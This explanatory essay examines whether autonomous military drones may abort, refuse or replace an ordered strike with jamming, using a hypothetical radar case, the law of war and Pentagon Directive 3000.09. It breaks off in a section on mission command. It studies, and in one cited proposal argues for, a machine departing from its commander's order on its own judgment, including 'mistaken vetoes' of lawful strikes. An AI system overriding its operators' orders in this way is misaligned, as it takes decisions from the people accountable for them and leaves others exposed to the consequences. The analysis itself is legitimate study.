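# Should autonomous military systems be allowed to choose non-kinetic options over ordered strikes, and who is accountable for the choice?

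## What does it mean for a machine to choose something other than the ordered strike?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, some of them crude. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, includes mines, certain loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and close-in defences against incoming missiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an ICRC position paper, explains that after a person switches the weapon on, sensor readings of heat, shape, movement or radio signals trigger the use of force whenever they match a stored "target profile". The person does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

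A commander orders a strike, and the autonomous system instead jams the target, disables it, sends a warning, waits or flies home. This problem is less familiar than that of machines that might attack too readily, which is the subject of much of the public argument about autonomous weapons. Should armed forces allow a machine to do less than it was ordered to do, and who is accountable for what follows?

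No treaty yet governs autonomous weapons as a class. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as a United Nations transcript records. In November the treaty's members gave the group two more years to develop an instrument. But they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

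### Who picks the target, and who picks the means

An ordered strike is a destructive attack on a target that a commander has directed the system to engage. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon fits this situation badly because it depends on who selects the target, and here a person has already done so. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected. The ICRC likewise excludes from its definition systems that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a pre-defined target.

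The UN expert group defined autonomous weapons by capability. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said in September, as the group was finishing its work, that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a particular formation that military personnel have chosen from a class of objects from which the machine chooses. On that reading, a drone that can find its own targets would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even when a commander has named the target.

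None of these definitions quite covers the choice at issue. After a person has selected the target, a machine could still decide whether to use force against it and by what means.

"Choose" here is shorthand for software computing one output rather than another from sensor data and stored rules. The question does not depend on the machine having a mind. The ICRC resists even the word "decision" because, in its view, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

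### The radar case

In a hypothetical case, a commander orders an armed drone to destroy a mobile air-defence radar, and the drone then loses the radio link to its operators. The radar threatens a friendly aircraft that has a crew of two and is due in minutes. As the drone closes in, its sensors detect people beside the radar, probably civilians. The drone can strike, jam the radar or turn back, and nobody can send it new orders.

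The broken link matters because it removed the usual safeguard, a human operator who supervised the drone in real time and could intervene. According to the ICRC, almost all of today's autonomous weapons have such an operator. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon does nothing without a person's action, and "on the loop" when the machine can act but a person can always step in. The human is "out of the loop" when the machine selects and engages targets with no human intervention. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places lethal autonomous weapons in this last group, but says the boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is a matter of degree.

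Every option can go wrong. A strike may kill the bystanders. Jamming may fail or stop too soon. If the drone turns back, the radar is still working when the aircraft arrives. The apparent bystanders may also turn out to be the radar's own crew. If the machine blocks or replaces a strike that was lawful and needed, it has made a mistaken veto.

### Kinetic is not the same as lethal

A non-kinetic action works by means other than blast, impact or fragments. The drone's non-kinetic option is jamming, which floods the radar's receiver with radio energy so that the aircraft's echo disappears in the noise. Cyber disruption and warnings are also non-kinetic.

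An ordinary missile is both kinetic and lethal, but non-kinetic weapons can also kill. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Non-Kinetic Means*, a short catalogue entry, defines the term as the ability to create effects without explosives or physical momentum, and lists chemical and biological means alongside directed energy and hacking. A nerve agent is therefore non-kinetic, though it can kill a great many people. Blunt impact rounds, by contrast, work by physical momentum alone, but their makers design them to stop a person without killing. War on the Rocks describes guards firing them from shotguns during a 2005 riot at Camp Bucca, an American-run prison camp in Iraq. They were largely ineffective because the prisoners moved out of range or shielded themselves with sleeping bags. The same article describes dazzling lasers, which are neither kinetic nor lethal and warn approaching people by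 briefly obscuring their vision.

Official usage has not always separated the kinetic/non-kinetic distinction from the lethal/nonlethal one. An article from ALSSA, a U.S. military centre for doctrine shared between the services, roughly defines "kinetic" as destroying the target. It reports that the editors of joint doctrine replaced the word with "lethal" and "nonlethal", although the meanings differ somewhat. According to NDU Press (2019), the word is absent because the people who write joint doctrine could not agree on a definition. The essay *The Language of War* treats the kinetic/non-kinetic pair as an attempt to cover acts that are hostile and hurtful but not necessarily lethal, which is probably why the words survive despite their removal from doctrine. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy lists the two pairs separately, as "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic".

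A drone that jams the radar is using a non-kinetic option, but under American policy it is not using a non-lethal weapon. The policy describes non-lethal weapons as ones that stop a target from functioning without gross physical destruction and with relatively reversible effects. A jammer seems to fit that description, but the policy does not apply to electronic warfare or cyber operations, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives* points out.

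The label "lethal" has a more basic problem. Many states at the UN talks wanted to drop the word, arguing that the law of war does not sort weapons by lethality and that lethality is an effect, not a characteristic, of a weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland among them. The radar case supports their argument. If the jamming fails and the radar guides a missile to the aircraft, two people die even though the jamming destroyed nothing.

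### Four forms of machine restraint

Machine restraint is the umbrella term for a system that aborts, delays, refuses or replaces an ordered strike.

A system aborts when it breaks off an attack because a condition attached to the order has failed. If the commander had told the drone to destroy the radar only if nobody was close to it, the drone would be following the order by turning back when people were there. A system delays when it holds the strike until something changes, such as the link returning or the people walking away. In the radar case, the aircraft are minutes away, so the drone has little time to wait, and a long enough delay has the same result as turning back.

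Refusal means declining or departing from an instruction because it conflicts with a higher-ranking rule or goal. Arthur Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, gives the example of a weapon that is commanded to "destroy that target" and does not comply because many civilians are nearby. He doubts that a person whom a machine has stopped in this way has really complied with the law. A refusal can look exactly like an abort, with the drone flying the same route home. In an abort, though, the commander made the stopping rule part of the order, whereas in a refusal somebody, perhaps a programmer or a ministry lawyer years earlier, ranked the rule above the order.

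Substitution goes further because the system carries out a different, less destructive action in place of the ordered strike. It can also count as refusal on Holland Michel's definition, since it departs from the instruction, but it deserves its own name because the machine performs an act that nobody ordered, such as jamming the radar. Aborting the strike may have terrible consequences for the aircraft, but it adds no new use of force, and the commander can at least say that the drone took no action.

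If the machine jams a radar instead of destroying it, the jamming may also disturb other receivers in the area, some of them civilian. It works only while the jammer keeps transmitting, and with the link down, the aircraft's crew may fly on believing the threat has gone. Jamming also needs a legal assessment, and it is not obvious who made one. The ICRC holds that the users of an autonomous weapon must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before they activate it. If commanders should take the same care over whatever the machine may do instead of striking, each added option gives them more to foresee.

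### A menu or open discretion

How much of this worry remains depends on the kind of permission the machine has. One kind is a menu of options that people have approved in advance, with conditions for each. For example, the drone might strike if it detects no civilians, jam the radar if it does, and return to base if the jammer fails. The other kind is open discretion, where the system receives a goal, such as protecting the aircraft while sparing civilians, and decides for itself how to achieve it. It might then send the radar a false signal or fly low over the people to scare them off, which are options the commander may not have considered.

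When a machine chooses from a pre-approved menu, somebody has authorised the substitute even though nobody ordered it on the day, so an investigator has a signed document to start from. Open discretion gives the investigator much less, and it conflicts more directly with the ICRC's call to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

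A menu limits what the machine can do, but the machine must still judge whether the conditions for each option are met. The condition "if it detects civilians" requires judgement when the drone's sensors indicate only that the people are probably civilians. The ICRC observes that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective are difficult to reduce entirely to a quantitative formula. A menu with vague conditions can leave the software nearly as much to decide as open discretion does.

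### The legal and moral vocabulary

Five legal and military terms recur in the debate, and the radar case touches all of them.

Distinction is the rule that parties to a conflict must always tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Military radars are easy to classify because the ICRC considers them military objectives "by nature", but the people standing beside one are harder to classify.

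Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target will probably also harm civilians. It forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. For the drone, that means weighing the danger to the bystanders against the value of removing the radar before the aircraft arrives.

Precautions in attack are duties to verify targets and take feasible steps to limit civilian harm, including in the choice of means. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains many of these duties, addresses some of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC takes this wording as a sign that the duties fall on human beings.

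Rules of engagement are a state's own orders on when and how its military may use force. They are often stricter than the law, so a strike on the radar could be lawful and still break them.

Meaningful human control is the demand, not yet a settled rule, that people understand and influence a use of force enough for it to count as their decision. States disagree about how much is enough. At the September session, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement should not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. On that view, a drone that has lost its communications link might still be under control, provided its commander had set the limits of the mission beforehand.

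Three more terms apply when something goes wrong, and people often use them interchangeably. A person is morally responsible for a harm when it is fitting to blame them for it, which usually requires that they had some control over the outcome and knew, or should have known, what might happen. A person is legally liable when a court can punish them or order them to pay compensation. Serious crimes ordinarily require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, which a machine does not have. Accountability is the duty to explain an act, submit to an inquiry and accept the consequences. It can attach to an office, so a commander may have to account for a failure that she did not cause and that nobody would blame her for. A responsibility gap exists when blame for a harm seems appropriate but no person meets the usual conditions for it.

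There is wide agreement that the machine cannot be held responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition to the UN expert group, welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* makes the same point about legal responsibility. Responsibility could still fall on the commander who gave the order, the officials who approved the menu of options, or the engineers who wrote the software that classified the people as civilians.

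### Permission and accountability

The radar case therefore raises two questions. Should a state be allowed to field a drone whose software can jam the radar instead of carrying out the strike its commander ordered? And if the drone does this and the aircraft's crew or people on the ground then die, who is accountable?

Whether a machine should be allowed to choose and who is accountable for its choice are separate questions. A general could accept responsibility for everything the drone does, and punishment for its errors, while the drone remained so poor at recognising civilians that nobody should let it choose. Drones with a jamming option might also save many lives over a long war, yet in the one case where the jamming failed, perhaps nobody would have acted wrongly. The ICRC's position paper shows that the two questions can be separated in practice, since it sets out at length which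 autonomous weapons states should prohibit or restrict but leaves the problem of holding users to account outside its scope. A ban on machine restraint would not remove the question of accountability either, because somebody would have to answer for sending a drone that could not stop itself from destroying the radar and perhaps killing the people beside it.

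## Does the law of war ever require the less violent option?

The law of war forbids some strikes, such as any aimed at civilians, and permits others, but it generally doesn't require anyone to attack a lawful target. If the drone turns back from the radar, its state hasn't broken the law of war, even if the radar then guides a missile into the aircraft. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) call the law's permissive character uncontested and use it to support a moral argument about a soldier's freedom to spare someone he could lawfully kill.

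The freedom to choose between a lawful strike and a less violent option belongs to the warring party and its chain of command. A commander may order any lawful strike, even one she could have skipped, and national military law usually decides what happens to a subordinate who does not carry it out. The law of war requires a drone to hold back only when it forbids the strike. Otherwise, a state may build a drone that holds back or one that carries out every lawful order.

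### Civilians near the target

Most of the rules that require less force protect civilians, and the main ones are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts some of the Protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as obligatory.

Article 57(2) contains the proportionality rule and the precautions in attack, including the duty to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Only feasible precautions are required, and states usually read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. The same paragraph requires an effective warning before an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. So the law can sometimes require a non-kinetic act. Here, though, a warning would also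 alert the radar's crew, and the need for surprise is a common reason for not giving one.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article defending the legality of autonomous weapons, points out that an attacker who has met these duties may lawfully go ahead with a strike knowing that it will harm civilians. The people beside the radar are only probably civilians, but the assessment must treat them as civilians because Article 50 of the Protocol requires this in cases of doubt.

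The duty to minimise harm may oblige the commander to jam the radar instead of striking it, depending on her purpose. If she only needed to get one aircraft past, and the jammer can reliably blind the radar for those few minutes, a strike that would kill bystanders is hard to justify. If she wanted the radar gone for the rest of the campaign, jamming would not achieve her aim, so it is not a real alternative. The order to "destroy the radar" fits both purposes, so software given only the order cannot determine whether the law requires it to jam.

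Another difficulty is that the duty concerns means and methods "of attack", and jamming may not be an attack. A lawyer could therefore argue that a commander must compare weapons with each other but need not consider a jammer. That would be odd, because she would have to choose a small bomb over a large one but could ignore a jammer that worked as well as either and hurt nobody.

Article 57(2) also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The text does not limit this duty to planners, so it also covers a pilot who sees an unexpected crowd. In the radar case, with the link down, only the software can act on what the sensors detect. The drafters in 1977 had no reason to ask whether something can "become apparent" to a machine alone. A state could respect the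 duty by building a drone that aborts, or by restricting drones that cannot abort to places where civilians are very unlikely to appear. This duty is the best legal argument for machine restraint, but it supports only aborting or delaying a strike, not replacing it with a non-kinetic option.

When several military objectives offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to select the one whose attack endangers civilians least. If the radar drew its power from a generator truck parked well away from the bystanders, and destroying the truck would silence the radar just as well, a state bound by the Protocol would have to attack the truck instead. The United States holds that this rule is not customary law, while the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists it as binding on all states. A drone that applied Article 57(3) by itself would be selecting a target that no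 commander had named, which requires much more autonomy than using a jammer does.

### People who surrender or cannot fight

Article 41 protects enemy fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of action. Fighters qualify if they are in the other side's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only while they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

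According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, machines do not have to read intentions to recognise surrender, because the law requires a clear outward sign, such as raised hands or a white flag. Critics of autonomous weapons say that machines cannot read intentions, but the article claims that they can reliably recognise such signs and that some existing systems already do. Incapacity is harder to recognise. The test is whether the attacker "should" have recognised it, and the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, judges people on the information reasonably available at the time. So an infantryman in a trench may have to notice that an enemy is unconscious when a pilot overhead would not.

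If the radar's crew switched it off and walked away with their hands up, the drone could not lawfully target them. It could still attack the radar, but lawyers disagree about how much the attacker must weigh the danger to surrendered soldiers nearby. The Protocol's proportionality rule mentions only civilians. If the crew raised their hands while the radar kept tracking the aircraft, they would probably not be protected, because they would still be taking part in a hostile act.

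### Must an attacker capture when it could kill?

If the crew have not surrendered and can still fight, they are lawful targets. Lawyers have argued since 2009 about whether an attacker must still spare such people when it easily could. That year, the ICRC published guidance on civilians who lose their protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities. In Section IX, the ICRC said that force against anyone who lacks that protection "must not exceed what is actually necessary" for a legitimate military purpose. It acknowledged that the specific rules of the law of war do not expressly regulate how much force an attacker may use against a lawful target, and derived the limit from the general principles of military necessity and humanity.

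One of its examples is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an attacking air force by phone. He is probably a lawful target. But if the side under attack firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to arrest him without extra risk to themselves or to the people around him. The ICRC expected the limit to matter in settings like this, which resemble policing, and to add little in large battles between organised forces.

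The experts it consulted disagreed sharply. Some thought lethal force was lawful only where capture was impossible, while others saw no duty to capture at all. But none claimed that soldiers must accept greater risks to save an enemy's life, or that they may kill an enemy when there is manifestly no military need.

W. Hays Parks, an American law-of-war specialist who took part in most of the consultation, withdrew his support. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* sets out his objections. In his view, a person's status as a combatant, or a civilian's participation in the fighting, already establishes the military necessity of attacking him, so the attacker does not have to show it again. Parks also thought graduated force would not work in combat. He argued that rifle rounds often fail to stop a person and that an attacker who hesitated to use overwhelming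 force could die.

He also criticised an earlier attempt to base the limit on Article 52(2), which defines military objectives, because that article applies only to objects. The radar is an object, but its crew are not. Under Article 52(2), the radar is a military objective if its "destruction, capture or neutralization" offers a definite military advantage, and jamming neutralises it. But the article only identifies what an attacker may target and does not rank neutralisation above destruction.

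Goodman (2013) argues in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* that the duty to capture has a firmer basis in treaty law. He relies on Article 41 of the Protocol and on Article 35, which bans superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. The duty he defends rules out only killings that are manifestly unnecessary. In one of his examples, a fighter hides at the bottom of a well with a handgun but no provisions or rope to get out. The soldiers above have plenty of time, but they drop three grenades on him.

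Goodman concedes that no treaty article spells out such a duty towards enemy fighters the way Article 57 does for civilians. He also concedes that states may show restraint as a matter of policy, not law. British guidance from 2003, for example, let soldiers on duty open fire only when they had no other way to prevent a danger to life. He answers that the critics should find state practice that contradicts the duty. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) disputes his reading of the legal scholar Henri Meyrowitz, arguing that Meyrowitz was writing about weapons whose wounds inevitably kill a disabled soldier after the battle, not about the choice to kill instead of capture.

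Other critics reject the duty itself. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, hold that the law allows lethal force as a first resort against enemy fighters until they are out of action. Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, also finds no duty to wound or capture, and adds that soldiers rarely have the chance to wound an enemy instead of killing him. But he would treat fighters whom the other side has effectively captured as out of action even before anyone has physically seized them, so he would often reach the same result as Goodman.

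Goodman's critics have the stronger case on current law. Shany and Shereshevsky, who want to derive new limits on autonomous weapons from general principles, report that key states and commentators largely rejected the ICRC's guidance on this point. The two sides differ less in practice than in theory, because hardly anyone defends killing the man in the well. Even Goodman's rule would not protect the crew in the radar case. As he explained on Lawfare, the rule applies when capture is equally effective and puts the attacker's forces at no risk. Jamming might fail, and the two people in the approaching aircraft are part of those forces.

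### The stricter human rights standard

Human rights law demands much more restraint than the law of war. Police may intentionally use lethal force only when they cannot otherwise protect life, and they must try lesser means first if those have a real chance of working. The same standard can bind soldiers doing police work, such as making arrests in occupied territory far from any fighting.

The law is less clear during combat. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life continues in war, but that the law of war determines which killings count as arbitrary. Some governments, including that of the United States, deny that certain human rights treaties bind them outside their own territory. Israel's High Court took a middle position in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which the ICRC's guidance cites. It ruled that the army may not attack a civilian taking part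 in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means, but that soldiers need not attempt an arrest at too great a risk to their lives. The court thought arrest might be especially practical under occupation.

A radar about to guide a missile at an aircraft is part of open hostilities, so the law of war would normally govern the strike. If the police standard applied instead, the danger to the aircrew might still justify lethal force against the radar's crew. But the drone would have to try jamming first if that was likely to work, and the risk to bystanders would weigh far more heavily against a strike.

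### Does a machine have to take more risks?

Most versions of the duty to capture excuse soldiers who would have to risk their lives, but that reason doesn't apply to machines. A drone could fly low to look at the people beside the radar, or a ground robot could guard the man in the well all night. Perhaps the law should require more restraint of machines than of soldiers, since hesitation would risk only hardware.

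The argument is strongest under Article 57(2), because what is "feasible" already depends on what a force can do. A second, lower pass to identify people might be too dangerous for a pilot but quite feasible for a drone. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, go further, arguing that future commanders will have to use AI as part of their duty to take precautions, and will have to respect its decisions not to follow orders. They add that the machine could arguably bear a heavier burden than a human in assessing information. But their proposal assumes systems with enough decision-making ability to count, at first sight, as "conscious", which is much more than a drone needs to recognise a radar. Most lawyers also read the duty as applying to the equipment a force has available, not as requiring it to buy better equipment.

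The argument is weaker for enemy fighters. The risk to soldiers is an exception to a duty that most states do not accept, so removing the exception does not create the duty. A flying drone also cannot take prisoners. Its restraint can endanger people other than the attacker, as in the radar case, where the aircrew bear the risk if the drone does not strike. Losing the drone could matter too. Goodman suggests that mere military inconvenience might not justify killing someone, but having a drone shot down before it has dealt with the radar is more serious than an inconvenience.

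Planners' choices matter more when there is no pilot. Goodman observes that the law could hold planners to a higher standard than a soldier with a split second to decide. He gives the example of planners who equip soldiers with only machine guns to clear unarmed civilians from a bridge. Planners who draw up a drone's menu of options have time to think and consult lawyers, so they could not use the heat of battle as an excuse for sending it with only a missile when a suitable jammer was available.

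### When jamming counts as an attack

Many of the rules on precautions apply only to "attacks", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers generally judge violence by its effects. Releasing a nerve agent is an attack even though nothing explodes, and so is burning out the radar's receiver with a burst of microwaves.

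Jamming has no such lasting effect, and military lawyers have traditionally not treated jamming communications as an attack. The dispute over whether loss of function counts as damage mainly concerns cyber operations. Israel treats a cyber operation as an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage or injury. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial statement of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts would also count a loss of function if the repair requires new physical components. The ICRC counts any operation designed to disable a computer, whatever the method. France includes even a temporary loss if the adversary has to act to restore the system. On most of these views, a few minutes of jamming is not an attack, but a cyber operation that erased the radar's software might be.

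If jamming is not an attack, the drone can use it without the proportionality assessment that a strike requires. This makes it legally easier to replace a strike with jamming, but it also gives civilians less protection from the jamming. Article 57(1) still requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Jamming that would probably also disable an airliner's landing system and cause a crash could count as an attack because its foreseeable effects are violent.

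Some less destructive acts are illegal even if they would save lives. The drone could not lawfully drop tear gas to drive the bystanders away from the radar, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare. Misleading the radar with a false echo would be a lawful ruse, but the drone could not imitate a medical aircraft's identification signal. A machine with open discretion would have to apply all these prohibitions itself, whereas lawyers could check each option on a menu in advance.

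### The drone's legal options

The table applies the Protocol to the radar case. It assumes that the jamming itself would not cause serious harm to civilians.

| Situation | Destroy the radar | Jam the radar | Turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radar's crew are nearby, and they have not surrendered | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Civilians are nearby, the expected harm is not excessive, and jamming would protect the aircraft less well | Lawful if attackers take feasible precautions | Lawful | Lawful |
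| Civilians are nearby, and jamming would serve the commander's purpose equally well | Probably unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The expected harm to civilians is excessive | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |

The law of war does not require the drone's state to act against the radar at all, so even where it forbids the strike, it does not require the drone to jam the radar instead. A commander who still wants to stop the radar may have to use the jammer, but she may also leave the radar alone. Any duty to protect the aircraft's crew would have to come from their own state's national law, or perhaps from human rights law.

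## What do current military rules let a machine decide?

The law of war usually leaves a state free to strike a radar, jam it or leave it alone, so the state's own rules determine how much of that choice a machine may make. The most detailed public rules are in U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, which was issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in 2023. The directive sets strict rules on who selects the target but few on who selects the means. It requires weapons to stop in some circumstances, but no provision covers a machine that does something else instead of striking.

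As Lawfare explains, the directive only determines which systems need an extra review before development. It does not ban any weapons, though many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it does.

### When the weapon must stop

A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats told the UN expert group in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. Because the requirement concerns only the use of force, it does not obviously cover a drone that holds its fire against its commander's wishes, though that drone would also override her judgment.

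A more specific rule requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", which means aborting or delaying. If the commander had made the absence of civilians one of her limits, the drone would have to break off its attack on the radar, because nobody can give it more input with the link down. If she had not, the people beside the radar might not trigger the rule.

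A drone that jams the radar neither terminates the engagement nor requests further input. A lawyer could argue that the drone may end its missile attack and then begin a separate, non-kinetic engagement of the same target. That reading works only if the commander also intended the jamming, so the answer depends on her orders.

The directive also treats excessive caution as a fault. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and the glossary says this does not mean never engaging targets. A drone that turned back whenever it was unsure of a target would not meet that standard, although the directive has no term for a machine's mistaken decision not to strike.

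### Which drones need senior approval

Autonomous weapons ordinarily need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the department's research chief before development and its acquisition chief before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders cannot easily check how the reviews work in practice, since a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

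Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment rather than people). The table shows how the 2023 rules apply to some possible designs.

| Design | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that can strike or jam only the radar its operator selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
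| A drone that carries only a jammer and selects which radars to jam | Probably not, because of the non-lethal, non-kinetic exemption |
| An attack drone that carries a missile and a jammer and selects its own targets | Yes |
| Software that breaks into the radar's computer | The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities |
| A supervised system that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No, because of an exemption for local defence |

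The drone in the radar case fits the first row if it can attack only the radar. Under the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, software can handle tasks such as tracking a target and timing the shot, so long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The directive doesn't list choosing between a missile and a jammer among these tasks, but its list is open-ended. A state could therefore let a drone replace an ordered strike without any of the senior officials reviewing the drone. This is a strange result for a rule about human judgment over force, and it happens because the rule uses target selection as its test.

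Some armed systems that select their own targets are also exempt from the senior review, but only if an operator supervises them and they defend bases, vehicles or vessels against materiel targets. An attack drone that selects its own targets could avoid the review only through the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. In the directive's flow chart, that exemption covers weapons that "only" apply such force, so adding a jammer to an armed attack drone would not exempt it.

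Even a drone equipped only with a jammer may not qualify for the exemption, which covers force used in accordance with the department's policy on non-lethal weapons. That policy does not apply to electronic warfare. The 2012 directive gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of what the exemption covered, which suggests that it was meant to include jammers, but the 2023 version dropped the example.

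Even with lighter review, every weapon under the directive needs a legal review and realistic testing. The Pentagon's chief tester can also require further tests of each new operating state, presumably including a mode for jamming instead of striking. Jamming can disrupt friendly radios, so American forces keep lists of frequencies that their jammers must avoid. If the drone started jamming without being ordered to, it might block a channel that the approaching aircraft needed.

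### When the link fails

Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications could engage only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule. It lists degraded communications among the causes of failure and relies on the general duty to terminate the engagement or ask the operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two texts and found the definition of an autonomous weapon almost unchanged, except that the word "human" no longer appears before "operator".

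Neither version would stop the drone from destroying the radar after the link dropped, because the commander had already selected that target. But the older rule would have barred the drone from attacking the radar's generator truck instead, even if that endangered fewer civilians. Under the 2023 rules, a drone that could switch to the truck by itself would count as autonomous and need the senior review. Both versions therefore place much tighter limits on a machine's ability to change the target than on its ability to change the means used against it.

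### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, described the 2023 version as the first major update in more than a decade. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. The 90-day deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published anything newer than the 2023 version.

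The memorandum hints at what a new version might contain. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which excludes machines. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Under that policy, a drone could still abort or jam in conditions the Pentagon had approved, but a refusal rule that the manufacturer had written on its own authority would be much harder to defend.

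Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

A week after the memorandum came out, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hasty rewrite could weaken testing and curtail commanders' judgment. He listed the ability to terminate an engagement among the existing safeguards. Others want clearer definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the current definitions, while CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike.

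Targeting doctrine is also changing. In April, the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revision also raises the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

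Written rules are also only a partial guide to what programmes do. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible-AI strategy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, not all of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Without that monitoring, nobody will notice how often a drone wrongly holds back.

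### Escalation of force

Soldiers already follow escalation-of-force procedures, under which they begin with mild measures and move to lethal force only if those fail. At checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops first used signs and lights to stop an approaching car, then fired warning shots, then shot at the car itself, and shot at the driver last. They could skip steps when a threat was too close.

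Software could follow such a sequence fairly easily, since officers and lawyers write the steps in advance. But the procedures are meant for dealing with people whose intentions are unclear. The driver may be a bomber or someone whose brakes have failed, and each warning gives the soldiers more information. Under American rules of engagement, once a senior authority declares an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members without warning them or waiting for a hostile act. The radar's crew would normally belong to such a force, and the commander has already decided to attack.

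The procedures are evidence that armed forces accept graduated force and can write it down as rules. But they do not permit a soldier or a drone to use less force after being ordered to destroy something, so they are of limited help in the radar case.

### Can substitution be obedience?

Mission command is a better argument for substitution. Commanders state the result they want and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it, an approach that owes much to the German army's tradition of *Auftragstaktik*. U.S. Army doctrine calls for subordinates to use "disciplined initiative", which means acting within the commander's intent when the original plan no longer fits the situation. If an officer is ordered to take a bridge so that a convoy can cross, but finds a safe ford nearby, securing the ford may serve that intent better.

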